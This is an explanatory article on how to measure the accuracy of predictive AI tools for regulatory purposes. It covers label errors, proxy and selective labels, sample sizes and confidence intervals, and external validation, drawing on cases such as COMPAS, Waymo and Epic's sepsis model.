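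One way to do this is to work backwards from assumed error rates. In the example, an assessor who sees 140 melanoma labels and assumes the labellers are right 95% of the time can solve 140 = 0.95M + 0.05(1,000 − M), which gives M = 100 real melanomas. The same method recovers the tool's true sensitivity and specificity. The 140 labels also rule out some assumptions. If the labellers had called 15% of the harmless moles melanomas, and at least that share of the real ones, there would be at least 150 melanoma labels.

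*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that reads brain scans for signs of stroke, applies this method. Two radiologists had read the scans, but the dataset kept only their final consensus, so the researchers could not measure how often the two had disagreed. They recalculated the software's results assuming that the consensus had a sensitivity of 95% to 99% and a specificity of 97% to 99.9%, and reported the range. They also ran 50,000 simulations with randomly drawn error rates and discarded those that implied negative numbers of patients. The resulting bounds depend on the assumed error rates and on the software and the radiologists making unrelated mistakes.

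The accuracy of two imperfect tests can be estimated without correct labels if the tests make their errors independently. *Ensemble‐based label adjudication (EBLA)* describes how the statisticians Hui and Walter did this by applying both tests to two populations with different prevalence. The six unknowns are a sensitivity and a specificity for each test and a prevalence for each population. Each population yields three independent proportions, which gives six equations. But a tool trained on radiologists' labels tends to share the radiologists' blind spots, and the calculation would then count their shared errors as correct answers.

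### When the label stands in for something else

Panels and corrections rest on the assumption that the labels are at least meant to measure the right thing, which is often untrue in criminal justice. Courts want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but nobody observes all crimes, so developers train and test risk scores on what the authorities record. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) lists the usual substitutes as rearrest, reconviction and reincarceration.

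The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to rate defendants' risk from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with arrest records from the following two years. It counted any score above 4 as a prediction of rearrest.

| | Not rearrested | Rearrested |
|---|---|---|
| **Score 1–4** | 2,681 | 1,216 |
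| **Score 5–10** | 1,282 | 2,035 |

COMPAS was right about 4,716 people, a statistical accuracy of 65.4%. Its sensitivity was 63% and its specificity 68%. The 61% that ProPublica highlighted is its precision. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would have been right 55% of the time.

Even these labels contained ordinary mistakes. In a sample of 400 cases, the journalists had matched 3.75% to the wrong person's records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a more serious error. ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff only to people who were not rearrested, which left too many rearrested people in the data. The rearrest rate should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%.

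The correction barely changes the false-positive and false-negative rates or the overall accuracy, but it shrinks COMPAS's advantage over predicting "no rearrest" for everyone. If the error rates stay exactly the same, COMPAS is right 66% of the time, while predicting "no rearrest" for everyone is now right 64% of the time. Precision falls from 61% to about 52%.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether untrained people could do as well as COMPAS. Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that they gave online workers short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward County defendants. The workers' pooled answers were right 67% of the time, against 65.2% for COMPAS, a difference that was not statistically significant. COMPAS uses 137 pieces of information, but Dressel and Farid matched its accuracy with two, a defendant's age and number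 of prior convictions.

All of these figures measure rearrest, not reoffending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines how far the two differ, using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Averaged across the states, police made an arrest in 73% of murders, 63% of aggravated assaults, 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. For simple assault, the arrest rate was 26% in Memphis but 54% in and around Nashville. These rates probably overstate how often offenses lead to arrest, because they leave out crimes that nobody reported.

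Suppose a tool flags 100 people in each city, and 60 in each group commit one simple assault. At those arrest rates, about 16 of the Memphis group and 32 of the Nashville group would be arrested. The tool's measured precision would be twice as high in Nashville, even though it predicted assaults equally well in both cities. Arrests can also depend on the court's decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) notes that parole, probation and other release conditions affect rearrest more directly than reoffending.

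The gap between arrest and offence isn't random, so more data can make a model better at predicting the label but worse at predicting the crime. Data on a defendant's neighbourhood, for example, might improve predictions of arrest simply because police patrol some streets more heavily. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) shows that which facts to include depends on how one assumes rearrest relates to reoffending, and arrest data alone can't establish that relation.

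The right answer is also hard to define in hiring. Employers want to know who would do well in the job, but evaluations often use past hiring decisions as the label, as Coston (2026) points out in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. A tool can score well on such a test by repeating the recruiters' prejudices. A recruiting algorithm at Amazon, for instance, penalised applications from women's colleges. A manager's rating after a year is closer to what the employer wants to know, but it also reflects how well the manager and the employee got on. In welfare, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect fraud, but it used claims containing an inaccuracy as the label, which also covers honest mistakes.

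Coston proposes a check that doesn't require the true outcome. An analyst names something the tool should not be predicting, rescales the tool's scores to fit both that and the intended label, and tests whether the scores predict the intended label better. When she trained a model to predict law students' first-year grades from their admission test and college grades, its AUROC was 0.63 for above-median grades and 0.89 for whether the student was white. COMPAS had an AUROC of 0.70 for rearrest and 0.69 for being under 25, and her test could not establish that it predicted rearrest better. This result is inconclusive, because the test can confirm a difference but cannot prove that there is none. Even a pass would not show that rearrest is a good substitute for reoffending.

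### When only some people's outcomes are visible

A manager can rate only the people the company hired. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants commit crimes before trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It is made worse because recruiters, loan officers and judges try to choose people who will do better than the rest, so the known outcomes are a poor guide to how the others would have done.

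Suppose 1,000 loan applicants look identical in a bank's records. Loan officers also ask the applicants about their jobs but don't record the answers. Half have secure jobs, and 5% of them would default, compared with 30% of the other half. The officers lend only to the 500 with secure jobs, and 25 of them default.

A provider tests a credit model on these loans. The model has only the records, so it predicts "will repay" for everyone and is right about 475 of the 500 borrowers, or 95%. Among all 1,000 applicants it would be right about 825, or 82.5%. If the bank replaced its officers with the model, its default rate would rise from 5% to 17.5%. Testing on even a million past loans would not reveal this, because the officers had already screened out the riskier applicants by questioning them.

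Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the people in it who resemble those left out. Here, the accepted and rejected applicants already look the same in the data, so reweighting doesn't help. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that judges' decisions, too, probably depend on information missing from the data, and that ignoring this makes evaluations misleading.

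De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections can fail even when the records are complete. For instance, a bank that has never lent to anyone without a credit history has no such borrowers to give more weight to. They suggest filling the gap by treating the experts' decision as the label in cases where experts reliably make the same one. This seems reasonable for applicants who are obviously bankrupt. But if all the loan officers wrongly turn away self-employed people, a model that does the same will score well on the test.

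A more cautious approach is to report bounds. The model in the example is right about 475 borrowers and could be right about none, some or all of the 500 rejected applicants, so its accuracy among all applicants lies between 47.5% and 97.5%. That range is too wide to be much use to a buyer. If the bank assumes that between 5% and 40% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted, the range narrows to between 77.5% and 95%, and the dispute is then over whether 40% is a fair upper limit. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise derives ranges for some measures of error when the decision-maker knew more than the data show. It gets a single figure only by assuming that the recorded facts explain who was selected and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

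The bank could learn more by lending to 50 of the rejected applicants at random. About 15 would default, which would give an estimate close to the true rate of 30%, but with a wide margin of error. The bank would lose money on those 15 loans, and the borrowers would be left with debts they couldn't repay. A court would find it much harder to justify releasing defendants at random when a judge considered them dangerous, and an employer might be unwilling to hire randomly chosen applicants it had turned down.

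Medicine can use a less invasive version of random follow-up. Haggenmüller and colleagues included only lesions that doctors had found suspicious enough to remove, so their data can't show how many melanomas the doctors left in place. Removing harmless-looking moles to find out would be hard to justify, but a clinic can call patients back after a year, as the mole-triage specification requires. However, some patients don't return, and a slow-growing melanoma may still look harmless in those who do.

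### Uses that may have no right answer

Better labels may not solve the problem for some uses. Coston writes that when a tool fails her validity test, developers should reconsider how they defined the problem, including whether prediction suits the task.

Judgements of character are the hardest to treat as predictions. If two interviewers disagree about a job applicant's "integrity", no later event will prove one of them right. A provider of software that rates integrity from video interviews could test it against interviewers' ratings, but the score would only measure how well the software imitates those interviewers.

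Predicting a person's future is different, because there will be an actual outcome, but that outcome depends partly on the decision made about them. A defendant might turn to theft because they lost their job while in jail, or stay out of trouble because of a good probation officer. So a score can only be right about what would happen under a particular decision.

Defenders of prediction reply that judges have to decide anyway and are also guessing about the future, so the fair test of a tool is whether it predicts better than they do. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) extended Dressel and Farid's experiment to 645 online participants and three more datasets. On the original data, people again did about as well as COMPAS, with 64% against 65%. But those participants learned after every answer whether they were right, which judges rarely do.

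Violent rearrest happened in 11% of cases. COMPAS predicted it correctly 89% of the time, compared with 83% for people with feedback and 60% for people without it. Predicting "no rearrest" for everyone would also have scored 89%, so Lin and colleagues also compared how well people and risk tools ranked cases by risk. In one group of people on probation, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison or jail, compared with 74% for the half that an existing risk tool rated riskiest.

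This is good evidence that statistical tools can rank people by their chances of rearrest or reincarceration better than untrained volunteers can, but weaker evidence that they can do so better than judges. A judge may care more about one serious assault than about five arrests for shoplifting, and would then do badly on a test that counts arrests. Selective labels also complicate a direct comparison with judges, because outcomes are missing for everyone they detained.

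Better predictions may not lead to better decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* cites research by Megan Stevenson which found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory. A comparison with present practice should therefore cover what happens once people use the tool, as well as its predictions.

The comparison also needs an outcome that both sides accept as worth predicting. For a court tool, that could be a new arrest within two years of release, as long as the provider says the tool predicts such arrests and doesn't call it a measure of reoffending. In the Commission's request for standards, accuracy means how well a system performs the task it was designed for, so a test on arrests can't establish the accuracy of a tool sold to predict crime. The maker of the integrity software would have to replace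 "integrity" with something an employer can record, such as theft from the till, and then show that the software predicts it.

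## How much test data a claimed figure needs

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a measured figure depends partly on which cases happened to be in the test. Say a provider declares that its mole checker finds 90% of melanomas, and a hospital tests it on 100 melanomas from its own patients and gets 80%. If the provider's figure came from 1,000 melanomas, chance would rarely produce a gap that large, and the hospital has grounds for complaint. If the provider's figure came from finding nine out of ten melanomas, chance could easily explain the gap. The AI Act doesn't require the instructions for use to give the number of cases or a margin of error, so the hospital may be unable to tell whether the gap is more than chance.

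### Confidence intervals

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a share such as sensitivity, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Melanomas found | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
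|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 90% | 88% to 92% |

For sensitivity, n is the number of melanomas, not the number of patients. The mole-triage specification requires 5,000 consecutive patients. If each has one suspicious mole and 2% of the moles are melanomas, only about 100 patients count towards the sensitivity estimate. A tool that found 95 of those 100 melanomas would have an interval of 89% to 98%. The same test would estimate a specificity of 80% to within about one percentage point, because it would include about 4,900 harmless moles.

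### The zero-failure rule

The smallest useful test is one that the tool passes without a single miss. If a tool's true sensitivity is s, its chance of finding all of n melanomas is sⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95%, the test must be long enough that a tool at 95% would get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

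The provider therefore needs 59 melanomas. For a sensitivity of 99%, the same calculation gives 299. Dividing 3 by the acceptable miss rate gives approximately the same results.

Finding that many melanomas takes far more people. At a prevalence of 1%, and without preselecting cases, a provider would have to test about 5,900 people to get 59 melanomas. The numbers grow again if it must show the same result separately for five groups in the population:

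| Sensitivity to show | Melanomas, one population | People tested | Melanomas, five groups | People tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 95% | 59 | 5,900 | 295 | 29,500 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 29,900 | 1,495 | 149,500 |

This assumes five groups of equal size with the same prevalence. If one group made up only 5% of patients, the provider would have to test 118,000 people to find 59 melanomas in that group, unless it deliberately recruited from it.

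These are minimums, and a good tool can often fail tests this small. A tool that finds 99% of melanomas has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 cases without a miss, and about a 5% chance of doing so in all five groups. A fairer plan allows some misses and uses more cases. Showing that a tool finds at least 95% of melanomas takes 93 melanoma cases if one miss is allowed, and 124 if two are.

The provider has to choose the plan before the test starts. Suppose it plans for 59 cases, gets one miss, and then adds 34 more to reach 93. A tool at exactly 95% then has two chances to pass, which raises its chance of passing from about 5% to 7.5%. Further extensions would raise it again. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, uses the zero-failure rule to decide how far a test car must drive. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on automated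 driving, warns that simply extending the drive after a failure also inflates the error rate.

### Rare and severe events

The rule requires very large tests for road deaths. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND research institute, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

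They also asked how many miles it would take if the cars did have failures:

| What the test must do | For deaths | For reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million |

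*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like the last one use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This barely affects the figures in the table, since the first row doesn't use that distribution and the other two each assume nearly 100 deaths. The objection matters more for large improvements. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet with a 90% lower death rate could prove it is safer than human drivers in about 70 million miles. That can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles.

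The billions of miles in the table are needed to detect a small improvement over human drivers. A much safer fleet would need far fewer. By an exact calculation, a fleet could have one death in about 435 million miles and still show that its death rate is below the human one, and a fleet that is 90% safer would have a 92% chance of doing so.

### What driverless fleets can now show

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it was not free of deaths. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo as it turned into a parking lot, was thrown into the path of another car and died in hospital. The zero-failure rule counts this death regardless of who was at fault. The national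 death rate is also a poor comparison for city streets, and Waymo considers its mileage too small to test fatalities separately.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That implies about three crashes, compared with an expected 58. An exact 95% interval around three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even the upper end is far below 58, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The remaining doubts are about the comparison, such as whether police records of human crashes are complete.

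The same data are less convincing for individual cities. Waymo's table shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for both Austin and Atlanta. In Austin, human drivers would have had about 3.6 such crashes over Waymo's 21 million miles, which is just enough to show an improvement by the zero-failure rule. Atlanta's 8.6 million miles are too few, because human drivers would have had only about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about 15% of the time.

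The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 59% to 75% for the reduction. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human one.

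The IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other US operators must report their crashes but not their miles. In China, Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI notes that the government publishes no crash data. Nobody can calculate a crash rate or its confidence interval without both numbers.

Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, so the 271 million miles reflect average performance across those versions. The company correctly explains that splitting the miles by version would make differences harder to detect. But a new release has no miles of its own, so anyone who relies on the old record has to argue that the update didn't make the car worse. Waymo uses a separate set of pre-release checks for that purpose.

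### When cases are not independent

All the sums so far treat each case as a fresh piece of evidence. Medical test sets often contain several images of one patient, and a tool that misses a melanoma in one photograph will probably miss it in the next. Statisticians allow for this with the "design effect":

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of images per patient, and ρ measures how alike the tool's results are within a patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 100 melanoma images come from 20 patients, five each, and ρ is 0.5, they provide only as much information as about 33 independent cases. If the tool gets 90% of them right, the interval is about 75% to 96%, compared with 83% to 94% for one image from each of 100 patients. A provider that reports the second interval for such data overstates its evidence, perhaps without realising it.

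Patients from the same clinic can resemble each other, so a test on 5,000 patients from three clinics may provide weaker evidence than its size suggests. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that it may be better to split data into training and test sets by patient than by image. Splitting by patient gives a better idea of how the tool will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the test set on features of the images.

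For measures such as F1 or AUROC, which have no simple interval formula, developers usually use the bootstrap. A computer builds a new set the same size as the test set by drawing patients at random and putting each one back before the next draw, so some patients appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score on the new set, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The interval allows for clustering within patients only if the computer draws whole patients, with all their images, rather than single images.

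The bootstrap can't produce kinds of cases that the test set lacks. If the tool missed none of 59 melanomas, every redrawn set will also contain no misses, and the bootstrap interval for sensitivity will run from 100% to 100%. The zero-failure rule gives a lower limit of 95%.

Repeated answers to the same question raise a similar problem in tests of language models. The US standards agency NIST addressed it in a February 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). NIST's *New Report*, which summarises it, distinguishes two things a single score can stand for. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval, because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore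 differ significantly on the benchmark but not in general. Since the Act is concerned with how a system performs its task, generalized accuracy seems more relevant.

Asking each question several times can narrow the interval, but only by reducing the variation in a model's answers to the same question. The researchers also tried generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model together. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the mixed models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. However, they require more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

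Small samples are especially misleading when a system has to succeed every time. If a system completes a task five times out of five, a naive estimate of its chance of doing so 60 times in a row is 100%, but that chance is under 5% if its true success rate is 95%. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reduces this error by first estimating how success rates are spread across the tasks. With ten trials per task, the average error in the estimated chance of 60 straight successes fell from 12 percentage points to 5. On two of the paper's datasets, though, the naive estimate was more accurate for runs no longer than the number of trials.

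### Using the same test set again

A test set also loses value as a provider reuses it. Suppose a provider tests 20 versions of a mole checker, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, on the same 100 melanomas. Any one version has about a 6% chance of scoring 95% or more. If their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one of the 20 would do so is 69%. Versions of one product tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the best of the 20 scores would still tend to overstate the true sensitivity. An ordinary confidence interval around that score does not correct for the provider having chosen the best one.

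The problem gets worse if developers look at the melanomas the tool missed and adjust it to catch them. The score on those 100 melanomas then rises, but the tool may be no better at detecting others. The simplest protection is to keep a set of cases that nobody uses until the final test. A specification could also require the provider to state how many versions it tried on the test data, although an assessor would have trouble verifying the number.

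### Cheaper tests and their weaknesses

A provider can build an enriched sample by taking 59 confirmed melanomas from a hospital archive and adding a few hundred harmless moles, which costs far less than testing 5,900 people to find 59 melanomas. Precision then has to be recalculated for the real prevalence, which is easy. Sensitivity can also be wrong, because the archive may contain a larger share of thick melanomas, which are easy to recognise.

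Suppose a tool finds 99% of thick melanomas and 88% of thin ones. Its sensitivity is about 97% on an archive in which 80% of melanomas are thick, but about 91% in a screening programme where only 30% are. The tool therefore meets a 95% sensitivity requirement on the archive but not in use. Testing on a larger archive with the same mix would give a more precise estimate of the 97% figure, but would not bring it closer to 91%.

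Simulation has a similar weakness. Kalra and Paddock recommend it as a supplement to road tests, along with pilot studies and tests of particular scenarios. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who set off the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. If the simulator is realistic, these results provide evidence about deaths that we can't yet get from 271 million miles of driving.

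But human drivers caused these crashes, and software can fail in ways that people rarely do. A library of human crashes is unlikely to include a case like the one in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, though it wasn't cleared for freeways. The car stopped in a traffic lane, and an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

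### Which end of the interval has to pass

The mole-triage specification requires a tool to flag "at least 95% of melanomas". This could mean either that the measured figure, or point estimate, must reach 95%, or that the lower end of the interval must. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the interval should lie above the acceptance threshold, which the Act does not specify.

With 100 melanomas, the first reading allows five misses and the second only one. A third option keeps the lower-end rule but sets the threshold at 90%, which allows four misses. The table gives the chance that a tool passes under each rule, using a one-sided 95% limit for the lower end.

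| True sensitivity | Point estimate at least 95% | Lower end at least 95% | Lower end at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 93% | 29% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 95% | 62% | 4% | 44% |
| 97% | 92% | 19% | 82% |
| 99% | over 99% | 74% | over 99% |

Under the point-estimate rule, the public bears more of the risk. A tool with a true sensitivity of 93% passes 29% of the time, and it then misses 200 more of every 10,000 melanoma patients than the specification was meant to allow. Under the lower-end rule at 95%, the provider bears more of it, since a tool with a true sensitivity of 97%, comfortably above the requirement, fails four times out of five. Patients can also be worse off when a good tool fails. Kalra and Paddock make this point about self-driving cars, where wrongly concluding that a car is no safer than human drivers keeps people exposed to those drivers' errors.

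More data reduces both kinds of error. With 1,000 melanomas, the lower-end rule at 95% allows 38 misses, and the tool at 97% passes about 94% of the time. Under the point-estimate rule, the tool at 93% now passes less than 1% of the time. But at a prevalence of 2%, finding 1,000 melanomas requires testing 50,000 patients.

The better argument for using the lower end is that the point-estimate rule gives a provider with a weak tool a reason to run a small test. If the claimed sensitivity is 95%, a tool that finds 90% of melanomas has a 6% chance of passing with 100 cases but a 39% chance with 20. Under the lower-end rule, no tool can pass with 20 cases, because even a perfect score shows, with 95% confidence, only that sensitivity is at least 86%. Since the provider usually decides how large the test is, it seems right that too small a test should count against the provider.

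A standard that adopts the lower-end rule must also specify the type of interval. The figure of 59 melanomas assumes a one-sided limit, which allows a 5% risk of passing a bad tool. An exact two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% risk, so the tool must detect 72 melanomas without a miss for the lower end to reach 95%.

For very rare harms and very small groups, the lower-end rule may be impossible to meet before a product goes on sale. Kalra and Paddock mention one alternative, a "non-inferiority" test, which has to show only that a system is no more than a stated amount worse than the benchmark. The table's last column follows the same logic. Kalra and Paddock also recommend pilot studies and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in. In practice, the first users would then supply some of the missing data.

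## Whether a figure holds for other places, groups and individuals

A large test can rule out chance, but only for cases like those tested. If a provider tests its mole checker on 50,000 patients in Lyon in 2027, the narrow confidence interval around the result applies only to patients in that city and year. A hospital in Lisbon may still be using the tool in 2032, and the test doesn't show how accurate it will be there, even though Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle.

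### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released a model for detecting early signs of sepsis. The model regularly gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

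Epic developed its sepsis prediction model on records from three health organisations. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it at another, the University of Michigan's hospital system. They compared the model's scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019 with the patients' records, which showed sepsis in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

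Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but these were only 7% of the sepsis cases.

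Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* includes Epic's reply. The company said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it, and that Michigan's threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to flag more possible cases. The threshold argument is weak because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed at least as many cases. The tuning argument is stronger, and Epic built local tuning into its next version.

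Version 2 came out in 2022. Epic adjusts it to each hospital's past patients, and it uses a newer definition of sepsis, called Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
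| Threshold that finds 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that threshold | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and version 2 did better at every one. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

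Even with local tuning, a threshold from one hospital may not work at another. A threshold of 14 found 60% of cases at Michigan, so Emory's threshold of 37 would probably have found far fewer there.

The last row also affects how to read the sensitivity figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the definition of sepsis by then. If we count those patients as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to 42% at Michigan and to 54% at Emory.

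### Why performance changes between test and use

The most obvious cause is that hospitals treat different patients. At Emory, 72% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a long and complicated stay. If so, the model's sensitivity depends on the mix of cases, as it did for the tool tested on thick and thin melanomas.

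Hospitals also record the same illness differently. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. Some of the gap between 0.76 and 0.63 may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients.

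The timing of the predictions can matter even more. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined 77,582 stays at Michigan and calculated version 1's performance in three ways:

| Predictions that count | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
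| Only those that also came before staff ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could mean that a doctor had already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition. Without that information, the model did no better than guessing. Part of the drop may instead be because early predictions are based on less data. Still, a provider could truthfully declare an AUROC of 0.87 for a model that gave doctors almost no useful warning.

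According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, external tests of version 1 have produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The Michigan results show that AUROCs can differ that much at a single hospital, depending on which predictions the researchers count.

Performance can also change over time while the software stays the same. US quality measures now encourage hospitals to treat suspected sepsis early, which can change when antibiotic orders appear in the records. The definition of sepsis has changed too. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, from Becker's Hospital Review, Epic points out that the Sepsis-3 definition didn't exist when the company developed version 1 of its algorithm.

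Finally, staff act on the tool's output, which can make the tool look better or worse than it is. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection, which researchers identify from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the patient may be counted as having sepsis and the alert as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They consider it less likely because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and all four health systems had already been using alerts from version 1.

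Alerts that work have the opposite effect and lower the tool's measured sensitivity. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The tool flags 60 of them, and prompt treatment prevents sepsis in 20. The records then contain 80 cases, of which the tool flagged 40, so its measured sensitivity is 50% instead of 60%. The 20 patients whose sepsis was prevented count as false alarms. Running the tool silently, with staff unable to see its alerts, avoids both problems. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions this way, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

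### Averages that hide groups

The European Commission's text of Annex IV requires the provider to report "degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" and the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. The text doesn't list the groups, so the provider has to decide which ones to report.

Wong and colleagues checked version 2 by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences beyond those they would expect from each group's sepsis rate. Their dataset was unusually large, but dividing it soon leaves few sepsis cases in some groups. MetroHealth's 103,818 visits included only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. Dividing those 30 by sex and three age bands would leave an average of five per group, far below the 59 positive cases needed for even the smallest useful test.

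Checking one trait at a time avoids such tiny groups but can miss serious differences. The following invented table shows how many of every 100 honest benefit applicants a tool wrongly flags:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dutch background** | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| **Migrant background** | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| **Average** | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The tool wrongly flags migrant women twice as often as migrant men, although checks by sex alone and by background alone show no difference. A specification can't require separate figures for every combination of characteristics, but it could name a few that matter most for the intended purpose and require the provider to recruit enough people from each.

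### Why groups can't be equal on every measure

Even with unlimited data, a provider can't always give two groups the same error rates and the same precision. Let π be the prevalence in a group, s the tool's sensitivity and f its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity. The tool correctly flags a share πs of the group and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)f, so

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

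Dividing the wrongly flagged by the correctly flagged gives

(1 − precision) / precision = ((1 − π) / π) × (f / s)

If two groups have the same s and the same f, their precision can be equal only if π is also the same or the tool never raises a false alarm.

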